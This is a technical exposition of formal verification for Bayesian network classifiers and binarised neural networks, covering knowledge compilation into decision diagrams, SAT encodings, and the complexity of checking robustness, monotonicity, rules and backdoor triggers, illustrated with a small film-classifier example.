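# Formal verification of Bayesian network classifiers and binarised neural networks by knowledge compilation and Angluin-style learning

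## Classifiers as Boolean functions, and what compiling them means

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Engineers have verified digital circuits for decades, and the same techniques work on a machine-learned classifier if its inputs take finitely many values, as with medical tests that come back positive or negative, or pixels that are black or white. A verifier could in principle run such a classifier on every possible input, but in practice there are too many. For example, there are 2^256 possible black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels.

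One way to avoid this problem is to translate the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same output as the classifier on every input, and then compute whatever the verifier wants to know from the graph. Researchers have done this for Bayesian network classifiers, which reason with probabilities, and for neural networks whose neurons output only two values. They build the diagram either from the model's parameters, which is knowledge compilation, or from the model's outputs on chosen inputs. The second method follows Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning automata and relies on a SAT solver (a program that finds an assignment satisfying a Boolean formula or proves that none exists) to check each candidate diagram.

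### From a probability or a weighted sum to an answer

A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables that point to it. To turn the network into a classifier, the designer picks one variable as the class and some of the others as features. An *instance* assigns a value to every feature. The classifier computes the probability of the class given the instance, and outputs 1 if that probability reaches a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise.

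Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use a small example with three pregnancy tests and a threshold of 0.9. Their network is a *naive Bayes classifier*, meaning that the features are independent of one another given the class, and in that case logarithms turn the whole calculation into a sum. Write O(c) for the odds of the class, Pr(c) divided by 1 − Pr(c). Then

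$$\log O(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \log O(c) + \sum_i w_{x_i}, \qquad w_{x_i} = \log \frac{\Pr(x_i \mid c)}{\Pr(x_i \mid \bar{c})}$$

where each observed value contributes its own weight of evidence. The threshold of 0.9 becomes 2.197 on this scale. The prior probability of pregnancy, 0.87, contributes 1.90. A positive urine test adds 1.92 and a negative one takes away 1.20, the other two tests contribute in the same manner, and the classifier answers 1 if the total is at least 2.197.

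Classifiers with quite different probabilities can give the same answers. Chan and Darwiche work out that the prior in this example could lie anywhere from 0.684 to just under 0.970 without changing the answer on any of the eight instances. All these variants have the same *decision function*, the map from every instance to the class that the classifier assigns. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) defines it as f(x) = 1 when Pr(c | x) ≥ T, for a threshold T, and f(x) = 0 otherwise. The function doesn't record how confident the classifier is. In the paper's university admissions example, with a threshold of 0.5, applicants with probabilities of 0.5642 and 0.9971 both get a 1. Proofs about the decision function therefore don't show whether the probabilities behind the decisions are accurate.

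A neuron computes a similar sum. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. With a *step* activation, the output is 1 if the total is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are also 0 or 1, the neuron computes a Boolean function, whatever its weights. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15X + 0.95Y − 1.05Z ≥ 0.52 (variables renamed). This happens when Z is 0 and at least one of X and Y is 1, or when all three are 1. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 give the same function.

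A naive Bayes classifier with 0/1 features already has this form. The neuron's weight for a feature is the difference between the evidence from a 1 and the evidence from a 0, which for the urine test is 1.92 + 1.20 = 3.12, and everything else goes into the bias. Shi and colleagues therefore use the same compiler for naive Bayes classifiers, logistic regression and single neurons. However, no single neuron can output 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. That takes several neurons in layers, or a Bayesian network whose features depend on each other even when the class is known. Such models still have decision functions, since a layer of step neurons passes only zeros and ones to the next.

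The literature uses the words "binary" and "binarised" for different networks. The *binary neural networks* of Shi and colleagues have 0/1 inputs and step activations, but real-valued weights. The group trains them with smooth activations, then replaces these with steps. In a *binarised neural network* (BNN), the weights are also restricted to two values, +1 and −1. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a BNN as a chain of blocks. Each block adds up its inputs with weights of ±1, rescales the totals using real-valued parameters and keeps only their signs. A final block picks the class with the largest total. Because every input counts for the same amount, each neuron inside a block reduces to a *cardinality constraint*, which requires at least k of n conditions to hold, where each condition specifies whether a particular input must be on or off.

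### A film classifier

A small example from Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2019), in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs*, makes all this concrete. A Bayesian network classifies films by four yes/no features: A (adapted screenplay), G (great cinematography), F (famous cast) and M (marketing). Once the probabilities are out of the way, its decision function is

F AND (A OR G OR M).

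A film is classified as positive if it has a famous cast (F = 1) and at least one of the other three features. Of the 16 instances, 8 have F = 1, and one of those has none of the other three features, which leaves 7 positive instances.

A single neuron that fires when A + G + M + 3F ≥ 4 outputs 1 exactly when the film has a famous cast and at least one other feature, since a famous cast alone gives 3 and the other three features together give at most 3. The Bayesian network has the same decision function, so both classifiers have the same diagram, and an algorithm that counts positive instances or looks for counterexamples on that diagram runs identically for both. The same tools therefore work for both families of model, even though they are trained very differently.

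Because the film function has a weight of 3, a binarised network needs several neurons to compute it. A single binarised neuron with all four features as inputs can only test whether at least k of four conditions hold. Depending on k, that test is true on 16, 15, 11, 5, 1 or 0 instances, whereas the film function is true on 7.

### Ordered diagrams and why they are easy to query

An *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD) is a graph that starts at one node, the root. Every node tests one 0/1 variable and has two outgoing edges, one for each value. Every path tests variables in the same fixed order, possibly skipping some, and ends in 0 or 1. The path whose edges match an instance's values ends in that instance's class.

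For the film classifier and the order A, G, F, M, the diagram has five nodes. The root tests A. If the screenplay is adapted (A = 1), the outcome depends only on whether the cast is famous, so the edge skips G and goes to a node that tests F. The edge for A = 0 goes to a node that tests G, and the edge for G = 1 leads to the same F node. If A and G are both 0, the film needs both a famous cast and marketing, so the path goes to a second F node and then to M.

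| Node | Tests | If 0, go to | If 1, go to | Function from here on | Share of instances with answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 (root) | A | n2 | n3 | F AND (A OR G OR M) | 7/16 |
| n2 | G | n4 | n3 | F AND (G OR M) | 3/8 |
| n3 | F | 0 | 1 | F | 1/2 |
| n4 | F | 0 | n5 | F AND M | 1/4 |
| n5 | M | 0 | 1 | M | 1/2 |

A full decision tree over four features would have 15 test nodes. Deleting any node whose two edges lead to the same node, and merging any two nodes that begin identical subgraphs, reduces it to five. Bryant (1986) proved in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that, for a given feature order, the result is unique and every other ordered diagram of the same function has more nodes.

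The proof is by induction on the number of variables. The root must test the first variable in the order on which the function depends, because a test of any earlier variable would have both edges leading to the same function, and the deletion rule would remove it. Fixing the root variable to 0 and to 1 leaves two functions of fewer variables, each of which has a unique diagram by the induction hypothesis. The merging rule determines which nodes these two diagrams share, so the whole diagram is unique. Two classifiers over the same features therefore agree on every instance exactly when their reduced diagrams, built with the same variable order, are the same graph.

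Deciding whether any instance gets a 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete for Boolean formulas in general. It is trivial on a reduced OBDD, because the function that is 0 everywhere has only one reduced diagram, the bare endpoint 0, so any other diagram has a positive instance. Walking down from the root while avoiding edges that go straight to 0 finds one in at most one step per variable.

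Counting the positive instances (*model counting*) takes one visit to each node, from the bottom up, as the last column of the table shows. Half of all instances have the value 0 for the tested feature and half have 1, so the share of positive instances at a node is the average of the shares at its two children. Skipped features don't change the share. The share is 1/4 at n4 (the average of 0 and 1/2), 3/8 at n2 (the average of 1/4 and 1/2) and 7/16 at the root (the average of 3/8 and 1/2). Multiplying 7/16 by the total of 16 instances gives 7 positive instances, as before. The work grows with the number of nodes, not the number of instances.

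The size of the diagram therefore matters, and it can depend heavily on the order of the variables. With F first, the film classifier needs only four decision nodes, the minimum for a function that depends on four features. Bryant gives an example in which order makes a much larger difference. The function has n pairs of variables and is 1 when both members of at least one pair are 1. If the order keeps the members of each pair together, the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes, counting the endpoints. If it puts all the first members before all the second members, the diagram has 2^(n+1) nodes, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of values in the first half. For 20 pairs, that is 42 nodes against about two million. Finding the best order is intractable in general, and for some functions every order gives a large diagram. Bryant showed that the diagrams for integer multiplication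 grow exponentially under any order.

This work also uses the *ordered decision diagram* (ODD), which extends the OBDD to features with more than two values, such as low, normal and high blood pressure. Each node has one edge per value, and queries remain fast.

A *sentential decision diagram* (SDD) is a Boolean circuit whose AND and OR gates are restricted in ways that make counting easy. In the film formula, the two inputs of the AND gate, F and (A OR G OR M), share no features, so their counts multiply. Within the bracket, adding the counts for A, G and M would include films with both A and G twice. Rewriting the bracket as A, or G without A, or M without either, makes the alternatives exclusive. They cover 4, 2 and 1 of the eight combinations of A, G and M, and F must be 1, so the total is 7 × 1 = 7. A circuit is called a d-DNNF if the inputs of every AND gate share no features and the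 inputs of every OR gate are mutually exclusive. An SDD is a stricter kind of d-DNNF that can branch on conditions over a group of variables, whereas an OBDD branches on one variable at a time. Shi and colleagues explain that every OBDD corresponds to an SDD, and that for some functions the SDD is exponentially smaller. Negating an SDD or counting on it takes linear time. Joining two SDDs with AND or OR takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but a long series of joins can still produce a very large SDD.

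### Compile once, query often

Translating a function into a form like these is called *knowledge compilation*. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) describe an off-line phase, which may be very slow, followed by an on-line phase, in which each query takes time polynomial in the size of the compiled form. The slow phase is worthwhile when the compiled form is used for many queries. They compare more than a dozen target forms by how compact they are and by which operations they make fast. More compact forms tend to make fewer operations fast. For example, d-DNNF circuits are more compact than OBDDs, and OBDDs are more compact than a plain list of all satisfying instances, on which nearly every query is easy. They advise listing the operations an application needs and then choosing the most compact form that supports all of them.

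Unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false, no method can compile every Boolean formula into a form of polynomial size that supports basic logical queries in polynomial time. The hope is that the classifiers people train in practice are not among the hard cases, but this can only be tested by measurement.

### How the work developed

Chan and Darwiche began this line of work in 2003 with an algorithm that compiles naive Bayes classifiers into ODDs. They wanted to test whether two classifiers agree on every instance and, if not, to count those on which they differ. In 2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche extended compilation to tree-shaped networks to explain single decisions. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) applied the same diagrams to verification, with case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment. Their July 2019 paper, which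 contains the film example, gave a compiler for Bayesian networks of arbitrary structure.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave the first exact translation of a deep neural network into a Boolean formula that a SAT solver could process. A SAT solver settles one yes/no question at a time and does not produce a diagram. In *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) learned the diagram from the network's outputs, using a SAT solver to check their guesses. A year later, Shi and colleagues compiled networks with real weights one neuron at a time, which let them handle images of 16 by 16 pixels.

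In 2021 Zhang and colleagues dropped the learning step and encoded binarised networks directly as decision diagrams, restricted to a chosen set of inputs. They report handling networks with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, whereas the learning method, by their account, handles only toy networks with 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. A follow-up came out in 2023. For Bayesian networks, *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) presents a faster compiler that also removes the restriction, in place since 2003, that the class variable have only two values.

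## Stating the property and knowing how hard it is to check

To prove a property of a classifier, we must first state it precisely in terms of the decision function f. "Small changes to the input do not change the answer" doesn't specify how small the changes are, which inputs count, or whether a few exceptions would matter. The definitions below specify these details for classifiers with 0/1 features. Several of these properties take only a few additions to check on a single neuron, but nearly all of them are intractable in the worst case on a network with several layers.

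Four digits stand for a film's features in the order A, G, F, M, so 0010 is a film with a famous cast and none of the other three features. The notation x[X=1] means the instance x with feature X set to 1 and the other features unchanged.

### Robustness

The Hamming distance d(x, x′) is the number of features on which two instances differ. Shi and colleagues define the *instance robustness* of x as the distance to the nearest instance with the other answer:

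$$r_f(\mathbf{x}) = \min\{\, d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) \;:\; f(\mathbf{y}) = 1 - f(\mathbf{x}) \,\}$$

If f is constant, no such instance exists and the robustness is infinite. In the film example, 0000 has robustness 2, because a positive answer needs a famous cast and at least one other feature. Every other instance has robustness 1. Flipping F changes the answer for any film with at least one of A, G and M, and 0010, which has only F, becomes positive if any other feature is added.

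*Model robustness* is the average of r_f(x) over all 2^n instances, which for the film classifier is (15 × 1 + 2)/16 = 17/16. The average weights all instances equally, including those that never occur in practice. *Positive model robustness* sums r_f(x) over only the instances with answer 1 but still divides by 2^n, which gives 7/16 here. The nine negative instances account for the other 10/16. *Maximum robustness* is the largest value of r_f(x), here 2.

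### Monotonicity, irrelevance and rules

A lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. Formally, f is *monotone* in X if f(x[X=0]) ≤ f(x[X=1]) for every x. The film classifier is monotone in all four features, since its formula contains no negation. If the inequality is reversed for every x, f is *anti-monotone* in X. We call f *unate* in X if it is monotone or anti-monotone in X. A feature X is *irrelevant* if f(x[X=0]) = f(x[X=1]) for every x.

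A monotone decision function does not guarantee monotone probabilities. *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders, 2012) treats the two as separate properties and gives an example in which raising the feature values lowers the probability of the class from 0.4 to 0.1. With a threshold of one half, the output is 0 both times, so the decision function shows no violation. For a two-valued class, however, monotone probabilities imply a monotone decision function.

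An *if-then rule* specifies the answer for every instance that meets a condition. The rule "if A = 1 and F = 1, the answer is 1" holds for the film classifier. The rule "if F = 1, the answer is 1" fails, but only on 0010. Conditions can also count features, as in "if at least three of the four features are present, the answer is 1". Five instances meet that condition, and the rule fails on one of them, 1101, because that film lacks a famous cast. A rule can also have the answer as its condition and a feature as its conclusion. For example, every film with answer 1 has F = 1, so F is a *mandatory* feature for that class.

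A constant classifier is monotone in every feature and has infinite robustness, but it is useless. A proof of either property therefore needs to be reported with the classifier's accuracy.

### All inputs, some inputs, and how many

Most of these properties have the form "for every x in S, some condition holds", where S is the input region. If S contains every instance, the claim is global. A claim that is false globally can be true on a smaller region. For example, no feature of the film classifier is irrelevant globally, but among films with an adapted screenplay its output depends only on F, so G and M are irrelevant there.

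The usual region for robustness is the set of instances within distance r of a given instance x. The classifier gives the same answer throughout this region exactly when r_f(x) > r. For small r, a verifier can try every instance. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 32,897 images within distance 2, including the original, but about nine billion within distance 5.

A yes/no answer also doesn't show how often a property fails. Robustness within distance 2 of 0000 fails on 3 of the 11 films in that range, because the three with F and one other feature have answer 1. The rule "if F = 1, the answer is 1" fails on 1 of the 8 films with a famous cast. To turn such a count into a probability, the verifier has to choose a distribution over the instances. If these eight films are equally likely, the probability of a counterexample is 1/8. If A, G and M are each present independently in 90%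 of them, it is 0.1³ = 0.001.

### What is easy for a single neuron

Complexity classes describe how hard these questions are. A question is in *P* if an algorithm can answer it in time polynomial in the size of the input, which here includes the classifier. It is in *NP* if every yes answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as a satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable. It is in *coNP* if every no answer has such a certificate. Verification questions tend to be in coNP because one counterexample certifies a no answer. A question is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every question in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Unless P = NP, no NP-complete or coNP-complete question has a polynomial-time algorithm.

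*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares single neurons with multilayer networks. For a single neuron, a greedy procedure computes instance robustness in polynomial time. If the neuron outputs 1, the verifier ranks the features by how much flipping each would lower the total, then flips them in that order until the total drops below the threshold. If the output is 0, the same procedure raises the total until it reaches the threshold. The film neuron fires when A + G + M + 3F ≥ 4. Starting from 0000, flipping F brings the total to 3, and then flipping any other feature brings it to 4, so two flips are enough to change the output. The procedure also works for naive Bayes classifiers, since they compute the same kind of sum.

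Maximum robustness is just as easy, because the most robust positive instance has the highest total and the most robust negative instance has the lowest. To test an if-then rule that fixes some features, the verifier sets each remaining feature to the value least favourable to the conclusion and checks the total. With A = F = 1 and the others at 0, the film neuron still reaches 4, so the rule holds.

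A feature can be irrelevant to a neuron even when its weight is nonzero. For example, if a neuron fires when 2X + 2Y + 2Z + W ≥ 4, W never affects the output. It could do so only if the other terms added up to exactly 3, and their sum is always even. With whole-number weights and threshold, a feature of weight 1 matters exactly when some subset of the other weights adds up to the threshold minus 1. Deciding whether such a subset exists is the NP-complete subset-sum problem, so deciding irrelevance is coNP-complete even for one neuron. A neuron is always monotone in a feature whose weight is zero or more. If the weight is negative, the neuron is monotone in that feature only if the feature is irrelevant, so checking monotonicity then requires deciding irrelevance.

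Counting is also hard for one neuron. Barceló and colleagues prove that, when some features are fixed, counting the matching instances with answer 1 is complete for *#P*, the class of problems that count the certificates of an NP question. If the weights are small whole numbers, however, the exact count takes polynomial time, and for any weights an algorithm can approximate the count to within a chosen percentage. Neither method works in general for networks with hidden layers. Such an approximation would have to distinguish a count of zero from a count of one, which is already as hard as satisfiability on a multilayer network.

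### Why several layers make the questions hard

A network with a hidden layer can represent any Boolean formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of features or negated features. The film function is already in this form, with the clauses F and (A OR G OR M). *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) shows how to translate a CNF formula into a binarised network. Each clause gets one hidden neuron, which fires when the clause fails, and the network outputs 1 if no hidden neuron fires.

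Every input affects a neuron whose weights are all ±1, so the translation feeds each feature into the network twice and cancels an unwanted feature by giving its two copies opposite weights. Inputs are −1 for off and +1 for on. For the clause (A OR G OR M), both copies of A, G and M get weight −1, F cancels out, and the bias is −5. If A, G and M are all off, the total is 6 − 5 = 1 and the neuron fires. If at least one is on, the total is at most 2 − 5 = −3 and the neuron doesn't fire.

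A fast algorithm for deciding whether such networks ever output 1 would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. Adding one feature extends the argument to other properties. Let g be a CNF formula and T a feature that does not appear in g.

- The function g AND NOT T is monotone in T exactly when g is unsatisfiable. Any assignment that satisfies g gives an instance whose answer drops from 1 to 0 when T is turned on.
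- T is irrelevant to g AND T exactly when g is unsatisfiable.
- If U is another new feature, g AND (exactly one of T and U) is unate in T exactly when g is unsatisfiable, because the value of U determines which way T pushes the answer.

Audemard and colleagues prove that nine queries of this sort, including counting and finding the nearest instance with the other answer, are NP-hard for binarised networks, networks of step neurons and random forests, but tractable for decision trees. They prove hardness only in the worst case, and leave the question of how hard the queries are on classifiers people train in practice to experiment.

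### Two proofs about robustness

Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether r_f(x) ≥ k is coNP-complete when f is given as a Boolean formula. The problem is in coNP because any instance x′ with d(x, x′) < k and f(x′) ≠ f(x) is a certificate that r_f(x) < k.

For hardness, take a formula g over n features in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), an OR of ANDs. Deciding whether g is a tautology, meaning true on every assignment, is coNP-complete. Add a new feature T and let f = g OR T. Since f is 1 whenever T is 1, f is constant exactly when g is a tautology. A constant function has infinite robustness everywhere. If f is not constant, every instance has robustness at most n + 1, because f has n + 1 features and no two instances are further apart than that. So for any instance x,

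$$g \text{ is a tautology} \iff r_f(\mathbf{x}) \geq n + 2.$$

The published proof uses a threshold of n + 1, but it should be n + 2. The proof relies on the claim, made in a footnote, that no non-constant function of n features has an instance of robustness n. An OR of n features is a counterexample, because when all the features are 1, the output changes only after all n are turned off, so that instance has robustness n. Now let g be an OR of n features, which is not a tautology. Then f is an OR of n + 1 features, its all-ones instance has robustness n + 1, and the published test wrongly reports a tautology. The mistake in the footnote is to treat robustness n as meaning that all n features can be flipped without changing the output, when it guarantees this only for n − 1. The theorem still holds, because the proof works with a threshold of n + 2.

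The second theorem, proved by Shi and colleagues, is that deciding whether positive model robustness reaches a given threshold is PP-hard. A typical question in the class *PP* is whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. PP contains both NP and coNP.

Let g be a CNF formula over n features and let f = g AND T. Every positive instance of f has robustness exactly 1, because turning T off changes the answer. Adding up the robustness of the positive instances therefore just counts them, and there are as many as there are assignments that satisfy g. After division by the 2^(n+1) instances of f,

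$$\text{positive model robustness of } f \;=\; \frac{\text{number of assignments satisfying } g}{2^{\,n+1}}.$$

Comparing this value with (2^(n−1) + 1)/2^(n+1) decides whether more than half of the assignments satisfy g. This requires a fractional threshold, although the paper defines the problem with an integer one.

The film classifier is an instance of the construction, with F as T and (A OR G OR M) as g. Seven of the eight assignments satisfy g, so the positive model robustness is 7/16, and the majority test is whether this is at least 5/16. The film classifier is also a single neuron. Whenever g is a neuron, g AND T is also a neuron if T is given a large enough weight. Computing positive model robustness exactly is therefore as hard as counting satisfying assignments, even for one neuron, although the robustness of a single instance is easy to compute.

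### Rules, monotonicity and triggers on networks

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is to check rules that other algorithms have extracted from a network, often using heuristics that can make mistakes. For networks with step activations and weights of −1, 0 or 1, checking an if-then rule, a rule that counts conditions, or a monotonicity rule is coNP-complete.

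The hardness proof for if-then rules reveals little about networks, because it uses an arbitrary formula as the rule's condition and something impossible as its conclusion. The rule then holds exactly when no instance meets the condition, whatever the network does. Rules with simple conditions are also hard to check, but there the difficulty comes from the network. Barceló and colleagues show that when the condition only fixes some features, checking the rule is coNP-complete for multilayer networks with ReLU activations (a ReLU neuron outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise). Finding the shortest such rule that explains a given answer is even harder.

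The monotonicity proof does depend on the network. Given a formula, we first evaluate it with every feature set to 1. If it is true there, it is satisfiable and we are done. Otherwise, we build a network that computes it. A function that is monotone in all its features and 0 at the all-ones instance must be 0 everywhere, so the network is monotone exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking monotonicity of ReLU networks has the same complexity as certifying robustness. A verifier can run two copies of the network side by side, require their inputs to agree except that one feature is higher in the second copy, and check whether the second output can ever be lower. A solver for ordinary robustness questions can handle this without modification. The same holds for a form of counterfactual fairness,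 in which changing a protected feature must never change the class. For a 0/1 feature, this property is the same as irrelevance. The equivalence concerns only worst-case difficulty, so a robustness certificate does not show that a network is monotone.

Some security questions are harder, such as whether a network has a *backdoor trigger*, a patch that forces one particular class whatever the rest of the input contains. In the film example, F = 0 is a trigger because it forces the answer 0, while no value of A alone forces either answer. The verifier must determine whether *some* patch works for *all* inputs. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, and Wurm proves that detecting triggers whose pixels come from a finite set of values is complete for it. A robustness checker can test one candidate patch, but polynomially many such tests cannot replace the search over patches unless a widely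 held assumption in complexity theory fails. Whether some instance has robustness at least k is also an exists-for-all question, so maximum robustness on a network belongs to the same class.

If a Bayesian network has variables that are neither features nor the class, computing a single answer can require summing over all their values. Van der Gaag and colleagues prove that deciding monotonicity is then complete for coNP^PP, the class of problems that would be in coNP if any PP problem could be solved in one step. Their proof adds a feature, much like T above, that forces the class to its lower value when turned on. For polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables, the problem is coNP-complete. They also give an approximate algorithm that may not reach a verdict but never wrongly classifies a network as monotone. They applied it to a cancer network used in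 practice and found a violation.

### Covering part of an image

The choice of region can make a hard question easy. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) considers a rectangular window that covers part of an image. If every pixel in the window can take its own value, deciding whether some window position and filling change the network's answer is NP-complete, so deciding whether no occlusion changes it is coNP-complete. The hardness proof uses a window as large as the whole image, but a 3 by 3 window of black-and-white pixels has only 512 fillings to try at each position.

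If all the pixels in the window must have the same colour c, the problem is in P, even when c can be any real number. For a fixed window position, the total of the k-th neuron in the first layer is m_k c + q_k, where m_k and q_k are constants. Its sign changes at most once as c varies, at c = −q_k/m_k. The N neurons in the first layer therefore divide the possible colours into at most N + 1 intervals. Within each interval the first layer's outputs are constant, so the network's output is too, and one test per interval and window position is enough.

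In Goyal and Dutta's example, a window of colour c hides four pixels of a six-pixel image, and the two first-layer neurons have totals 2c + 2 and 2c + 3. The breakpoints are c = −1 and c = −1.5, so three tests cover every possible colour.

The published algorithm tests the breakpoints and one colour just below the lowest. This works if every neuron switches on as c rises, as in the example, but otherwise it can miss an interval. A neuron with total 1 − c outputs +1 when c ≤ 1 and −1 when c > 1, but the algorithm would test only 1 and 0.9, so it would miss the colours above 1. Also testing one colour inside each interval fixes this and takes at most 2N + 1 tests per position, so the problem is still in P. The problem is easy for black-and-white images because there are only two colours to test.

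The table shows how hard each question is to answer on the classifier itself, before any compilation. S is the set of instances that match some fixed feature values, and c is a class. The results in the right-hand column are for networks of step neurons, except the result for triggers, which is for ReLU networks.

| Property | Formal statement | One neuron | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance robustness at least k | f(x′) = f(x) whenever d(x, x′) < k | P | coNP-complete |
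| Maximum robustness at least k | some x has r_f(x) ≥ k | P | in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Positive model robustness at least t | the sum of r_f(x) over all x with f(x) = 1, divided by 2^n, is at least t | as hard as counting, if the exact value is wanted | PP-hard |
| Monotone in X | f(x[X=0]) ≤ f(x[X=1]) for every x | immediate if the weight is at least 0, otherwise coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Unate in X | f is monotone or anti-monotone in X | always true | coNP-complete |
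| X irrelevant | f(x[X=0]) = f(x[X=1]) for every x | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| If-then rule | f(x) = c for every x in S | P | coNP-complete |
| Number of counterexamples to a rule | how many x in S have f(x) ≠ c | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Trigger on a set of features | some setting of these features gives f(x) = c whatever the others are | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Robust to a window of one colour | the answer is the same for every window position and colour | P | P |

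## Choosing between a single solver call and a compiled diagram

A solver can answer one yes/no question about a network without building a diagram, but each further question needs a new search. If a diagram takes C seconds to build and d seconds to query, and a solver takes s seconds per question, the diagram takes less total time after C/(s − d) questions.

Suppose a diagram takes an hour to build and then answers queries almost instantly. The SAT encoding in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* took about 77 seconds per image on handwritten digits in 2018, so the diagram would save time after about 47 images. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, cut the time per image to about 0.015 seconds for small networks trained to be easy to verify, and the diagram would then save time only after about 240,000 images.

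A compiled diagram is better than a SAT solver for counting counterexamples. The solver finds one per call, so listing a million takes a million calls, whereas the diagram gives the exact number in one pass. But a diagram that Zhang and colleagues build around a particular image can't be used to analyse another image.

### Turning a network into clauses

The 2018 encoding translates a BNN one neuron at a time, first reducing each neuron to a cardinality constraint. The real-valued bias and rescaling constants affect only the constraint's threshold, which can be rounded up to the next attainable value without changing any output.

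Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, work through a neuron with three inputs and weights of +1. After rescaling, it fires when

$$0.8\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2 + 0.37) + 2 \geq 0,$$

which means x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Writing each ±1 input as 2b − 1, where b is 0 or 1, gives b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 1.065. The neuron therefore fires when at least two of its three inputs are on. An input with weight −1 would enter the count negated, with the threshold adjusted to match.

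The inputs are A, G and M, and the output is v. A SAT solver accepts only clauses, so the encoding adds variables that keep a running count of the inputs that are on. The variable p is true when at least one of A and G is on, and q is true when both are.

| Definition | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p = A OR G | (¬A ∨ p), (¬G ∨ p), (¬p ∨ A ∨ G) |
| q = A AND G | (¬q ∨ A), (¬q ∨ G), (q ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬G) |
| v = q OR (p AND M) | (¬q ∨ v), (¬p ∨ ¬M ∨ v), (¬v ∨ q ∨ p), (¬v ∨ q ∨ M) |

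To prove a property, the verifier adds its negation to the clauses and checks whether they can all be true together. For example, the negation of the rule "if A and M are on, the neuron fires" sets A and M to 1 and v to 0. The first clause then forces p to be 1, and p and M force v to be 1, which contradicts v being 0. No counterexample exists, so the rule holds.

For the rule "if A is on, the neuron fires", the negation sets A to 1 and v to 0. Again p must be 1. Since v is 0, q and M must be 0. Since q is 0 and A is 1, G must be 0. This gives the counterexample A = 1, G = M = 0. On larger formulas, these forced steps don't settle every variable, so the solver has to guess a value and continue. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it.

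In a whole network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The final comparison between two classes also reduces to a count, because inputs to which both classes give the same weight cancel and the others count double. To check robustness, the verifier adds clauses that limit how far the image may change and require a wrong class to win. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network is robust at that image. To compare two networks, or a network with a candidate diagram in Angluin-style learning, the verifier gives both the same input variables and requires their outputs to differ.

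A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs up to about 5,000 extra variables for its running counts. For a network with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, the formulas in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, and each pixel's grey level allowed to change by at most 1, the SAT solver settled 180 of 200 digit images, while an integer programming solver settled 130.

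"Settled" includes images for which the solver found a misclassification. On digits with photographic backgrounds, the SAT solver proved 138 of 200 images robust to a change of 1. For a change of 5, it proved only 3 robust and left 96 undecided. The paper also describes splitting the formula after the first block. One solver call proposes outputs for that block, a second checks whether they can lead to a wrong answer, and each failure rules out a whole set of proposals. This reduced the number of undecided images from 96 to 84.

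### Solvers and networks made for each other

Jia and Rinard removed the running counts. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores "v is on exactly when at least k of these n inputs are on" as a single constraint and tracks how many inputs are on and off. In the example above, v must be on once two inputs are on, and off once two are off. If v is on and one input is off, the other two must be on. They report that MiniSatCS is more than a hundred times faster than an unmodified SAT solver.

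They also changed how the networks are trained. Setting weights to zero makes verification easier, but the effect depends on which layers the zeros are in. With an older method, 81% of the weights in a small image network were zero but only 16% of those in the first layer, and verification took 756 seconds per image on average. Their method, which trains a separate on/off mask for the weights, produced 84% zeros overall and 91% in the first layer, and verification took 0.002 seconds on average.

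A second change penalises high thresholds, because a neuron with a low threshold is easier to predict. On a larger network for handwritten digits, this cut the average time from more than 2,400 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.2%. Someone verifying a finished network can use the solver but not the training method, so they shouldn't expect these times.

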